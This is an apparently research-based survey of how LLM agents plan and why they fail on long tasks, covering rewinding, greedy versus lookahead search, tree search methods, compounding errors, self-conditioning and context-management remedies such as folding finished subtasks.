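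Changing the plan is not enough if an action has made the task impossible. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, a box pushed into the wrong corner can never come out. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back To Move Forward*, gave agents an extra action that rewinds the environment to an earlier state. They tested it with Qwen3-4B, both with prompting alone and after reinforcement learning. Each entry shows the success rate without and with rewinding:

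| Environment | ReAct prompt (%) | Trained without rewinding (%) | Trained to rewind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 6.0 → 6.5 | 54.6 → 51.6 | 58.8 → 63.5 |
| Sokoban | 7.0 → 6.8 | 70.3 → 68.9 | 76.6 → 87.5 |
| ALFWorld | 40.0 → 41.0 | 91.3 → 90.8 | 92.7 → 94.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 10.2 → 9.4 | 48.9 → 47.5 | 56.7 → 62.0 |

The option to rewind made almost no difference to the ReAct agent and slightly harmed the agent trained without that option. Only the agent trained to rewind benefited in all four environments. An agent evidently has to learn when to abandon a path and how far back to go.

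After a rewind, the agent keeps a written summary of what it learned from the abandoned path. With up to three attempts, the trained agent won 95.3% of its MineSweeper games, compared with 69.7% when it kept the raw record of the path instead of a summary. MineSweeper is an unusually favourable case because a player who hits a mine and goes back knows where that mine is.

A summary can also mislead the agent. For example, a note that the agent is holding a mug becomes false when the scaffold restores a state from before the agent picked it up. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore keeps lessons about the environment and past failures in the summary but leaves out the agent's current state. The method improved average success rates by up to 6.6 points.

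Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, train agents both to repair a mistake and to restart. They restore a failed run to the moment before its first error, give the model a hint and let it continue. They also have the model restart the task from the beginning with the same kind of hint. They then remove the hints from the successful runs and train the model on them, so that it learns to recover without hints.

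Rewinding works in games and in software that can restore a saved state. It can't recall an email or reverse the effects of a payment that someone has already acted on.

### When the path is already known

Some tasks rarely require an agent to go back because a person has laid out the steps in advance. In *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026) studied ten business processes drawn as flowcharts with 9 to 52 nodes. In each process, the inputs determined exactly which steps the agent should take. They built a specialist system that turns such flowcharts into ReAct agents and compared it with two general coding assistants, Cline and Roo.

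Agents from the specialist system made exactly the prescribed tool calls in 57.7% of runs, compared with 48.6% for Cline's and 38.1% for Roo's. Missed calls were the most common error for all three. Agents built by the general assistants tended to answer as soon as they had enough information, even when the process required more steps.

Borman and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could have followed these flowcharts exactly, but they tested only different ways to build a ReAct agent. They chose ReAct for its flexibility, because customers may correct their details or change their minds partway through, but their fixed test cases did not include such changes.

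*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compares ReAct with fixed workflows designed by hand. Both used DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same tools, and the fixed workflows cost less than half as much as ReAct on average.

A system can also explore first and choose its path afterwards. *ActionEngine* (2026) maps a website in advance, then writes a complete plan for each task and runs it without calling the model at every step. It completed 91.2% of its web tasks, compared with 82.7% for Claude Code, which worked step by step. Mapping also costs money, so the method saves money only if the agent uses the same site often enough.

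## Does choosing one step at a time lock in early mistakes?

Choosing one step at a time can lock in an early mistake when an action looks good at first, has bad consequences later and cannot be undone. In 2026 researchers proved that an agent relying only on step-by-step scores can do arbitrarily badly in such cases, and that looking one step ahead can be enough to avoid the mistake. But the proofs describe worst cases, and looking ahead requires a way to find out what an action would do.

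### Choosing by the local score

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning works like a greedy policy, which takes the action that looks best now without comparing where the actions lead. If û(s, a) is the agent's score for action a in state s, then

π_greedy(s) = the action a with the highest û(s, a)

For a language model, the score could be the plausibility it assigns to each next step. On this view, chain-of-thought prompting, ReAct and Reflexion all choose by local scores. Better reasoning may improve the scores, but the agent still commits to an action before comparing where the possible actions would lead.

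To isolate this problem, Wang and colleagues assume a predictable environment whose states and rules the agent knows. Each action earns a reward, which may be zero. The return R is the sum of the rewards over a horizon of H steps.

### Three propositions and a small tree

Suppose that an agent has two possible first actions. After either one, only one further action is available, and the agent can't go back.

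| First action | Score | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0 | 10 |

The greedy agent takes a and ends with nothing, although b would have led to 10. The first proposition generalises this example. For any horizon H ≥ 2 and any number M > 0, if a scores higher than b, there is an environment in which

R(greedy) = 0 and R(best) ≥ M

The proof uses the same tree with M in place of 10. Since M can be any size, there is no limit to how much the greedy agent can lose.

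The second proposition concerns beam search, which keeps the B partial paths with the highest total scores instead of only one. A beam of two keeps both a and b, so it can still reach the reward of 10. If we add seven decoy actions, each with a score of 0.6 and no reward, eight actions score higher than b, and a beam of eight drops b after the first step, before any reward has appeared. In the same way, for every B and M, there is an environment in which beam search drops the only path to a return of M and ends with zero.

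The third proposition is that one step of true lookahead can solve the problem. The agent simulates what follows each action and adds up the rewards:

value(a) = 0 + 0 = 0

value(b) = 0 + 10 = 10

It takes b, however many decoys there are. "One step" here means one step beyond the action itself, so each sum contains two rewards. In an appendix, the researchers count differently, and looking k steps ahead covers only k rewards. With that definition, they prove that lookahead has a similar weakness. If the rewards lie just out of its reach, the agent can lose at least

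R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where R_max is the largest possible reward for one step and the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks three steps ahead in a 21-step task can miss five such rewards.

### Traps in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a film and its director. An agent can answer a question by following links from an entity in the question to the answer. Wang and colleagues gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so missing facts could not explain a failure. They used Llama 3.1 8B by default and compared greedy choice, beam search with a width of eight, and two-step lookahead.

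The questions came from WebQSP, where most need one or two links, and CWQ, where most need two to four. Greedy choice became sharply less accurate as the required path grew longer. Beam search helped only a little, while lookahead lost accuracy more slowly.

The researchers also looked for traps at the first step. A trap is an action that has one of the highest local scores but makes the answer unreachable or much further away, when another action would still lead to the answer. Recovery is the share of runs that reached the answer after leaving the best path. The last row is for FLARE, the researchers' own search method.

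| Strategy | Trap chosen first, CWQ (%) | Trap chosen first, WebQSP (%) | Recovery, CWQ (%) | Recovery, WebQSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 56.3 | 51.8 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Beam search | 72.4 | 69.9 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| Lookahead | 24.7 | 18.9 | 21.4 | 26.4 |
| FLARE | 17.8 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 31.7 |

All the strategies did equally well when the researchers forced the agent to start with a correct action, and all of them failed when the researchers forced it into a trap. The first choice therefore explains most of the difference between strategies, and greedy choice seems to have been good enough for the rest of the path. But the paths are so short that the first step is a large part of the task, so the results are weak evidence about tasks with a hundred steps.

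The trap rates also call for caution because a trap has a high local score by definition, so an agent that chooses by that score will often pick traps. The figures also can't all describe the same questions. An agent that picks a trap on 51.8% of WebQSP questions and recovers from 6.1% of its errors can answer at most 51% correctly, but the greedy agent's reported accuracy is at least 73.8%. The trap rates may come from a harder selection of questions.

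### How FLARE looks ahead

FLARE uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations. Before each real action, it works like this:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions for the current state, and later for other states that the search reaches.
2. The scaffold simulates a path of up to three steps. At each state it follows the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + 1.4 × √(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)). Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that used the action, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there.
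3. A language model scores the whole path by comparing it with others. If the scaffold has already stored a score for a very similar path, it reuses that score.
4. The scaffold passes the score back to every action on the path and updates the averages.
5. After 16 simulations, the agent takes the first action with the highest average. It then plans again from the new state.

The square root in step 2 raises the scores of actions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that after ten visits to a state, one action has an average of 0.5 from eight tries and another has 0.4 from two. The formula gives 1.21 for the first and 1.63 for the second, so the next simulation tries the second. Passing values back lets a reward at the end of a path influence the choice at its start. Planning again after each action limits the damage from a wrong score.

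These are the average accuracies for four models, each with two scaffolds. GrailQA is a third collection, with more complex questions.

| Strategy | CWQ (%) | WebQSP (%) | GrailQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE did better than GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of six comparisons, and was 0.1 points behind in the sixth.

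With the 8-billion-parameter model, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens on average. Without the limit on proposed actions, it needed 61,000 tokens to reach similar accuracy, and without the stored scores it needed 34,000. Greedy agents failed mostly because of a bad early choice, while looping and stopping too soon made up a larger share of FLARE's failures.

### Are the scores the real problem?

The propositions fix the agent's scores first, without assuming anything about how well they reflect later rewards, and then construct an environment in which those scores are misleading. If each score equalled the best return still possible after that action, action a would score 0 and action b would score 10, and choosing the highest-scoring action would always be optimal. The proofs show that short-sighted scores can make an agent fail, but not that choosing one action at a time always does.

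A written thought can make the choice less short-sighted. An agent that writes "if I post the parcel now, I can't add the card" has considered a later consequence without any search. The environments in the proofs also don't let the agent go back, whereas a household agent that opens the wrong drawer can open another if it notices the mistake. In the knowledge-graph experiments, the lookahead agents saw more of the graph before choosing than the greedy agent did, so they had more information as well as a different rule for choosing.

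Earlier results support the view that score quality matters. In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 searched for solutions to the Game of 24 by proposing partial solutions and rating each one sure, maybe or impossible, sometimes after trying a few continuations. The search kept the best b partial solutions at each step.

| Method | Games solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 4 |
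| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49 |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 1 | 45 |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 5 | 74 |

About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first equation, which is the kind of early mistake that the greedy-policy argument predicts. With b = 1, the search also kept only one partial solution at each step, but it solved 45% of the games because its ratings took the rest of the puzzle into account. Widening the beam then helped a great deal, unlike in the second proposition.

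In small crosswords, the search could also return to an earlier word when the model judged that a remaining clue had become impossible. It filled in 60% of the words correctly, compared with 20% when it couldn't go back. But the model didn't recognise some rare words, so its ratings were sometimes wrong and it could reject a correct solution. Search also helped less with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, which solved only 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles. On GSM8K, where GPT-4 already scored 86% with chain-of-thought prompting, a simple version of the search raised accuracy only to 90%.

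### Trying out real actions

Tree of Thoughts searches over text, so abandoning a path wastes only tokens. To try another path, an agent that acts on a website or a set of files needs an environment that it can reset. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, which applies Monte Carlo tree search to ReAct. LATS usually samples five possible next steps, carries out each one and reads the real observation before rating the step. It follows the most promising step until the attempt ends, then uses the result to update the ratings of the steps that led to it. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong, as in Reflexion.

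These are the results with GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions and 50 WebShop instructions:

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | WebShop, success (%) | WebShop, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32 | 28 | 53.8 |
| ReAct, best of many attempts | 38 | 32 | 59.1 |
| Reflexion | 51 | 35 | 64.2 |
| LATS | 63 | 38 | 75.9 |

Like Reflexion, LATS received feedback on whether each HotpotQA answer it submitted was correct, which few real tasks provide. In WebShop, it could make up to 30 purchases for one customer and receive a score for each, but a real shop would charge for each one. LATS's lead over Reflexion in successful purchases is one or two tasks, which could easily be chance.

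The LATS search also used about 173,000 tokens per successful HotpotQA question, roughly 18 times what ReAct used per question in Xu and colleagues' test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge both the high token use and the need to return to earlier states.

### Can the model predict what an action would do?

If the agent can't undo its actions, it needs a simulator. The simplest choice is the language model itself. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this on 1,590 decisions in ALFWorld, each with four possible actions. The model predicted what would happen after each action, then scored the actions with its predictions in view. They used a planning program with complete location information to determine the best action.

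| What the model read about each action | Llama 3.1 8B, best action chosen (%) | Qwen3.8-27B, best action chosen (%) | Gemma 4 31B, best action chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Its own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

One step of true lookahead helped all three models, in line with the third proposition, but the models' own predictions didn't help. Llama predicted that 86% of the impossible actions would work. The larger models were better at spotting impossible actions, but mostly ones they had already scored lowest.

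Over whole games, however, Qwen's success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3% with its own predictions, about the same as with the true results (88.8%). Chen and Chen conclude that most of the benefit came from placing what the agent already knew next to each option, so the model didn't have to search a long context. Notes that only repeated what the agent had already seen in each place raised the success rate to 87.3%. Accurate prediction does not explain the gain, since the agent was right only 32% of the time when it went somewhere new because it had predicted that the object was there.

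Gemma succeeded 76.9% of the time with its own predictions, up from 70.9%, but it succeeded 77.6% of the time when it took its first choice of action without scoring any alternatives.

Even an accurate simulator helps only if the agent uses it well. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. Apart from the GPT-5 family, most of the models did worse on average with this option. Some rarely used it, and others misread the results or didn't act on them sensibly.

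Some systems replace the model's predictions with ordinary code. In *TESS* (2026), a language model writes a Python function for each type of action, such as opening something, and the search runs these functions instead of calling the model. *GATS* (2026) prepares its simulator in advance and makes no model calls during the search. Code takes little compute to run and is easy to check, but it works best when there are few types of action and their effects follow fixed rules.

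### Searching only within subgoals

The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, since b actions at each of d steps give b^d paths. Five actions over 12 steps give about 244 million. If the agent first divides the task into three subgoals of four steps each and searches them separately, there are only 3 × 5^4 = 1,875 paths to search.

Kumar, Khatri and Karande (2026), in *Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally*, combined tree search with ReAcTree, a method that splits a task into subgoals recursively, much as ADaPT does. They tested the combination on 100 ALFWorld tasks with Llama 3.1 8B:

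| Method | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 19 |
| ReAcTree (subgoals only) | 24 |
| Tree search only | 28 |
| Subgoals and tree search | 65 |

Neither part helped much alone, but together they more than tripled ReAct's success rate. The path counts overstate the reduction in search, because tree search never visits every path. Here it ran only three simulations of up to ten steps each before each action. The search also can't repair a badly chosen subgoal, and it still needs a household where it can try actions without consequences.

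A stronger model may make such a search unnecessary. Qwen3.5-9B did better than this with plain ReAct in Liu and colleagues' tests, although on different games.

### Do models trained to reason look ahead?

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for explicit search, because a trained agent still can't revise its early choices while it works. Their ALFWorld results give this claim little support. ReAct completed 61.3% of the tasks and FLARE completed 77.8%, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4%. FLARE and the trained agent therefore differed by about one task out of 200.

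In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more directly whether long reasoning contains useful lookahead. They had language models play four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, they turned 9,696 pieces of reasoning into trees of the moves and replies the model considered.

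Models that searched more won more often. But after the researchers controlled for how many first moves a model considered, looking further ahead made no significant difference to how often it won. On average, the models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. An earlier study estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead.

The researchers then compared several formulas for predicting a model's choice from its tree. The best formula scored each possible first move using only the position immediately after it. For every model they could test, this formula predicted choices better than one that passed values back from the end of each line of play, as FLARE does.

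They also edited the reasoning of three models to test whether it influenced the choice of move. Removing the final decision and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. When they put back only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the rate fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Putting back the deeper lookahead as well lowered it only slightly, to between 2.1% and 3.7%, so the deeper reasoning had little effect on the choice.

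This is the best evidence that models trained to reason can still be short-sighted, but the editing test could underestimate the value of deeper lookahead, because a paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead. The study also covers only one game and models released by 2025. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant moves may be sensible for these models. If their predictions become less reliable with each move, relying on predictions about distant moves could make their choices worse.

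## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

Success falls with task length for three reasons. Small chances of error at each step accumulate over many steps. An agent's earlier errors can make new ones more likely. The context also fills with old material, which makes the goal and the relevant facts harder to use. Success would fall even if the agent's accuracy at each step stayed constant, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that accuracy changes during a task. Keeping the context short can help, although several methods for doing so did worse than plain ReAct in a 2026 comparison.

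### How small errors multiply

Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and t steps right with probability

success = p^t

To find the length H at which the success rate has dropped to s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

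H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy (%) | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success | Success over 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 99 | 22 | 69 | 37 |
| 99.9 | 223 | 693 | 90 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula and points out that short-task tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. When p is close to 1, H at 50% success is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles H.

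### How checking changes the calculation

The formula holds only if the agent never corrects a mistake. If an agent with 99% step accuracy repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, only one step in a thousand goes permanently wrong, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

An agent has to notice an error before it can correct it. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, models that check their own reasoning without outside evidence do not reliably become more accurate, and sometimes become less accurate. A failed software test or an error message is a better sign that something went wrong.

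Another way to catch errors is to ask for the same step several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, sampled answers to each step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the samples are independent and the correct answer has a single rival, the correct answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99, a lead of two votes cuts the error rate per step from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, and a lead of three cuts it to about 1 in a million. Over a million steps, the chance of making no error is 36% with a lead of three and 99% with a lead of four. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

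Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model not trained to reason at length. A lead of three votes was enough because the model made only about one error per thousand steps.

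The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained the strategy, and each call added only the current position and the previous move, so no history built up. Answers were easy to compare because any two either matched exactly or didn't. Voting helps only if the samples don't tend to make the same mistake, so the scaffold discarded overlong and badly formatted answers, which often came with confused reasoning. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

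### Do real errors follow the formula?

Computing an MD5 hash is close to the task the formula describes, because one wrong step changes the result completely. MD5 turns any text into a fixed-length string of digits and letters. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120b tools for the arithmetic. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, the formula predicts success in 14% of runs.

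On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 were correct. That 62% success rate would correspond to a step accuracy of about 99.75%. But another 71 runs, some of them aborted during development, never produced a hash. Nearly half of these stopped within the first 24 calls.

The errors were also not independent. Seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, rounds 40 to 47, which would hardly ever happen if the model made errors at random.

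For more varied tasks, researchers often measure length by the time a skilled person would need. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. The success rate would then halve each time task length increases by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay. Tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time, and the two length columns in the table above have the same ratio.

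The actual gap is wider. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. Some researchers later took this kind of pattern as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such data can't support this conclusion, because the tasks may differ in difficulty. Suppose that step accuracy is 99.9% in half of the tasks and 98% in the other half, and never changes during a task. Overall success then falls to 80% at about 23 steps and to 50% at about 111. The second length is nearly five times the first, even though no agent became more reliable during a task. Researchers have to look at individual steps to find out whether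 accuracy changes during a task.

### An experiment with a running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is equally easy. The prompt contains a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The model doesn't need to plan, because each message gives the next word, and it doesn't need outside knowledge, because the list is in its context. Any failure must therefore come from carrying out the steps.

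The first test used seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to give each total without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest had almost perfect accuracy on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been the same at every step, it would have been about 95.5%, well below its actual accuracy on the first step.

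The researchers also scored each update separately, counting a turn as correct if the model added the next number correctly, even when the previous total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell over successive turns, so errors carried forward from earlier totals don't fully explain the decline. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

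### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The context was equally long in each case, so only the errors could explain a difference.

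Even when the history contained no errors, the models in the first test were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

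Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Scale had largely removed the loss of accuracy caused by length alone, at least over 100 turns. But the larger models' accuracy also dropped when the history contained errors.

A wrong value can persist even when it causes no new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, process a long list of records and number each one. It counted to 400 without error in all 20 runs. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a program stated the correct number before each message, the model returned to it within two steps every time.

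### Does reasoning remove the effect?

The Qwen3 models did not show self-conditioning when they could reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. The scaffold also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which they suggest may have made the model treat each new turn more independently.

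Gemma 3 models prompted to write out a chain of thought still did worse when their history contained errors. Telling them to check their previous total helped at first, but the checks took up so much of the context window that accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from the same instruction, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

A later experiment shows that models trained to reason can still be vulnerable. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 such models problems together with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check these before writing their own. These are the results for five of the models on 13 problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each:

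| Model | No earlier solution (%) | One wrong solution (%) | Two wrong solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models lost little, while Qwen3-32B lost more than 20 percentage points. Most of the open models tested also did worse when told explicitly that the earlier solution was wrong. In the Game of 24, where the researchers could compare the structure of two solutions, the models' attempts with a wrong solution in the prompt resembled that solution more than their attempts from scratch did.

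The two experiments put different kinds of error into the context. A wrong total in the running sum is a single number, which the model can ignore by adding everything up again, whereas a wrong solution to the same problem contains reasoning that the model may follow. An agent that has just failed at a subtask usually faces the second kind of error, because its context contains the failed approach.

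*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines agents based on small models that repeat a tool call right after it fails. Clearing the context removes the bad example, but it also removes the error message that explains what went wrong. The paper instead has the scaffold keep the record of the failure and block the model from writing that exact call again.

### How far the sum carries over to real tasks

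Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could add up in a single turn and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six. In 2025, the best models trained to reason managed far more, with GPT-5 reaching 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Newer models have since replaced all four.

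These numbers don't tell us how long a real task an agent can complete. An agent working on a website or a program has to choose among many actions, and several plans may be equally good. It can also undo some of its mistakes, whereas any error in the running sum counts as a failure. The researchers consider progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for completing long real tasks.

To look for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, they read a published collection of failed agent runs with annotators' descriptions of what went wrong. They counted failures in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes or misjudged its progress because of them. By this estimate, self-conditioning resembled about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, the benchmark of research questions. One WebShop agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through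 irrelevant results.

The percentages show how common the pattern is, but not whether earlier errors caused later ones. An agent may also repeat itself because the task is too hard for it or because its tools return nothing useful. Only a test that changes the history and keeps everything else fixed can identify the cause, and Sinha and colleagues ran such a test only for the running sum.

### When a longer task makes its first steps harder

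If step accuracy were constant, the first half of a long task would be as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this with chains of simple calculations. At each step, the model multiplied the previous result by one number and added another, and every result was a single digit. One version had 24 steps, and the other had 48, starting with the same 24.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The difference was concentrated near the halfway point. In a repeat of the experiment with other settings, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model made an error between steps 19 and 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued.

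In a further experiment, most of this effect came from the input. The long version had longer lists of numbers. These added only 144 tokens to the prompt, but they alone lowered success on the first 24 steps by 11.5 percentage points. Asking for more steps without lengthening the lists changed success by only 1.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of a larger drop.

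### How old observations crowd out the goal

In a ReAct agent, the context grows with every observation. Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel that costs less than 100 dollars and accepts dogs. The request takes up about 20 tokens, and each hotel page adds 2,000. After 20 pages, the request makes up about one two-thousandth of the context, and the rest includes dozens of prices and pet policies from hotels the agent has already rejected. Nothing in the context marks the dog requirement as still applying or the rejected hotels as irrelevant, so the agent may book a room within the price limit without checking that the hotel accepts dogs.

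Performance can suffer long before the context window is full. A language model uses its context through attention, which divides a fixed amount of weight among the tokens, so irrelevant text can take weight away from relevant text.

In Serval's counting test, the model lost count in all 20 runs when he inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, but never without that text. It still processed the individual records about as accurately as before. The extra text disrupted the count, which was the one value the model had to carry from step to step, much as an agent has to carry a budget or a list of unfinished subtasks. The prompts were never longer than about 24,000 tokens, in a window of 41,000.

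Useful text can do the same harm. In another version, each message came with a list of the record codes that the model had already seen. The list helped the model recognise duplicates, but the model lost count in all 20 runs and made its first error sooner than with the irrelevant text.

Long runs usually fail on realistic tasks. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wang et al., 2026) tested a ReAct agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents. The agent correctly answered 279 of the 287 questions it finished within 20 actions, but only 24 of the 170 that took 61 to 100. This doesn't prove that long contexts caused the failures, because hard questions take more actions and an agent that can't find the answer keeps searching.

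### What each remedy keeps and loses

The simplest remedy is to delete all but the last few turns from the context. This helped Gemma 3 keep its running sum correct for longer, because each new total depends only on the previous one. It would not work for the hotel search, because it would delete the condition about the dog, which appears at the beginning. Other methods are meant to shorten the context without losing what the agent will need later.

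| Method | What the agent can still read | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A short account of everything so far | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Outside notes | Whatever the scaffold or the agent loads from storage | Facts that nobody stored or looked up |
| Folding a finished subtask | The main steps and a message about the result | The steps inside the subtask |
| Parallel threads | The main steps and a status report on each thread | The steps inside each thread, and what one thread could have learned from another |
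| Consistency records | Recent steps and a selection from a complete record | Whatever the selection leaves out, until a later selection includes it |

Summaries are easy to add to any agent. When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold has the model write a summary and replaces the history with it. Because the timing depends on the number of tokens, this may happen in the middle of a subtask, when the agent still needs the details. If the scaffold has deleted the original, the agent can't get them back. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) treats summarising as a skill to train. It starts from the idea that a model reasons well with a short context, so it can learn from its own behaviour in short contexts.

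Notes kept outside the model preserve exact values. When Serval's program repeated the correct count before each message, the model made no counting errors in 20 runs, despite the irrelevant text. Without the reminder, it made errors in 15 of 20 runs. But the program always had the right number, whereas an agent that writes its own notes can record a wrong one. The planted number in Serval's other test shows how long such an error can last.

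Deleting too much of the record can lower success. In the MD5 experiment, gpt-oss-120b's success rate collapsed when the scaffold removed its reasoning from earlier turns. Moving that reasoning from its usual separate channel into the model's visible messages didn't help, and the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 of the 196 calls. In this case, the form of the record mattered as well as its content.

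How a scaffold divides the work may affect reliability more than how much text it removes. *LEAD* (2026) finds that giving the model each step as a separate problem improves reliability more than cutting old text from the context. However, a model that sees only one step can't notice an earlier mistake. The paper's method therefore looks a few steps ahead from each position and compares overlapping predictions, which leaves enough context to correct errors.

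### Folding finished subtasks

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, introduced FoldAgent, which removes old steps when a subtask is finished rather than when the window is full. The agent has two extra tools:

1. It calls branch with a description of a subtask, such as checking whether a certain musician won an award. It then works on the subtask with its usual tools and can still read the main context.
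2. When it has finished, it calls return with a short message about the result. The scaffold deletes every step since the branch began and adds the message to the main context.

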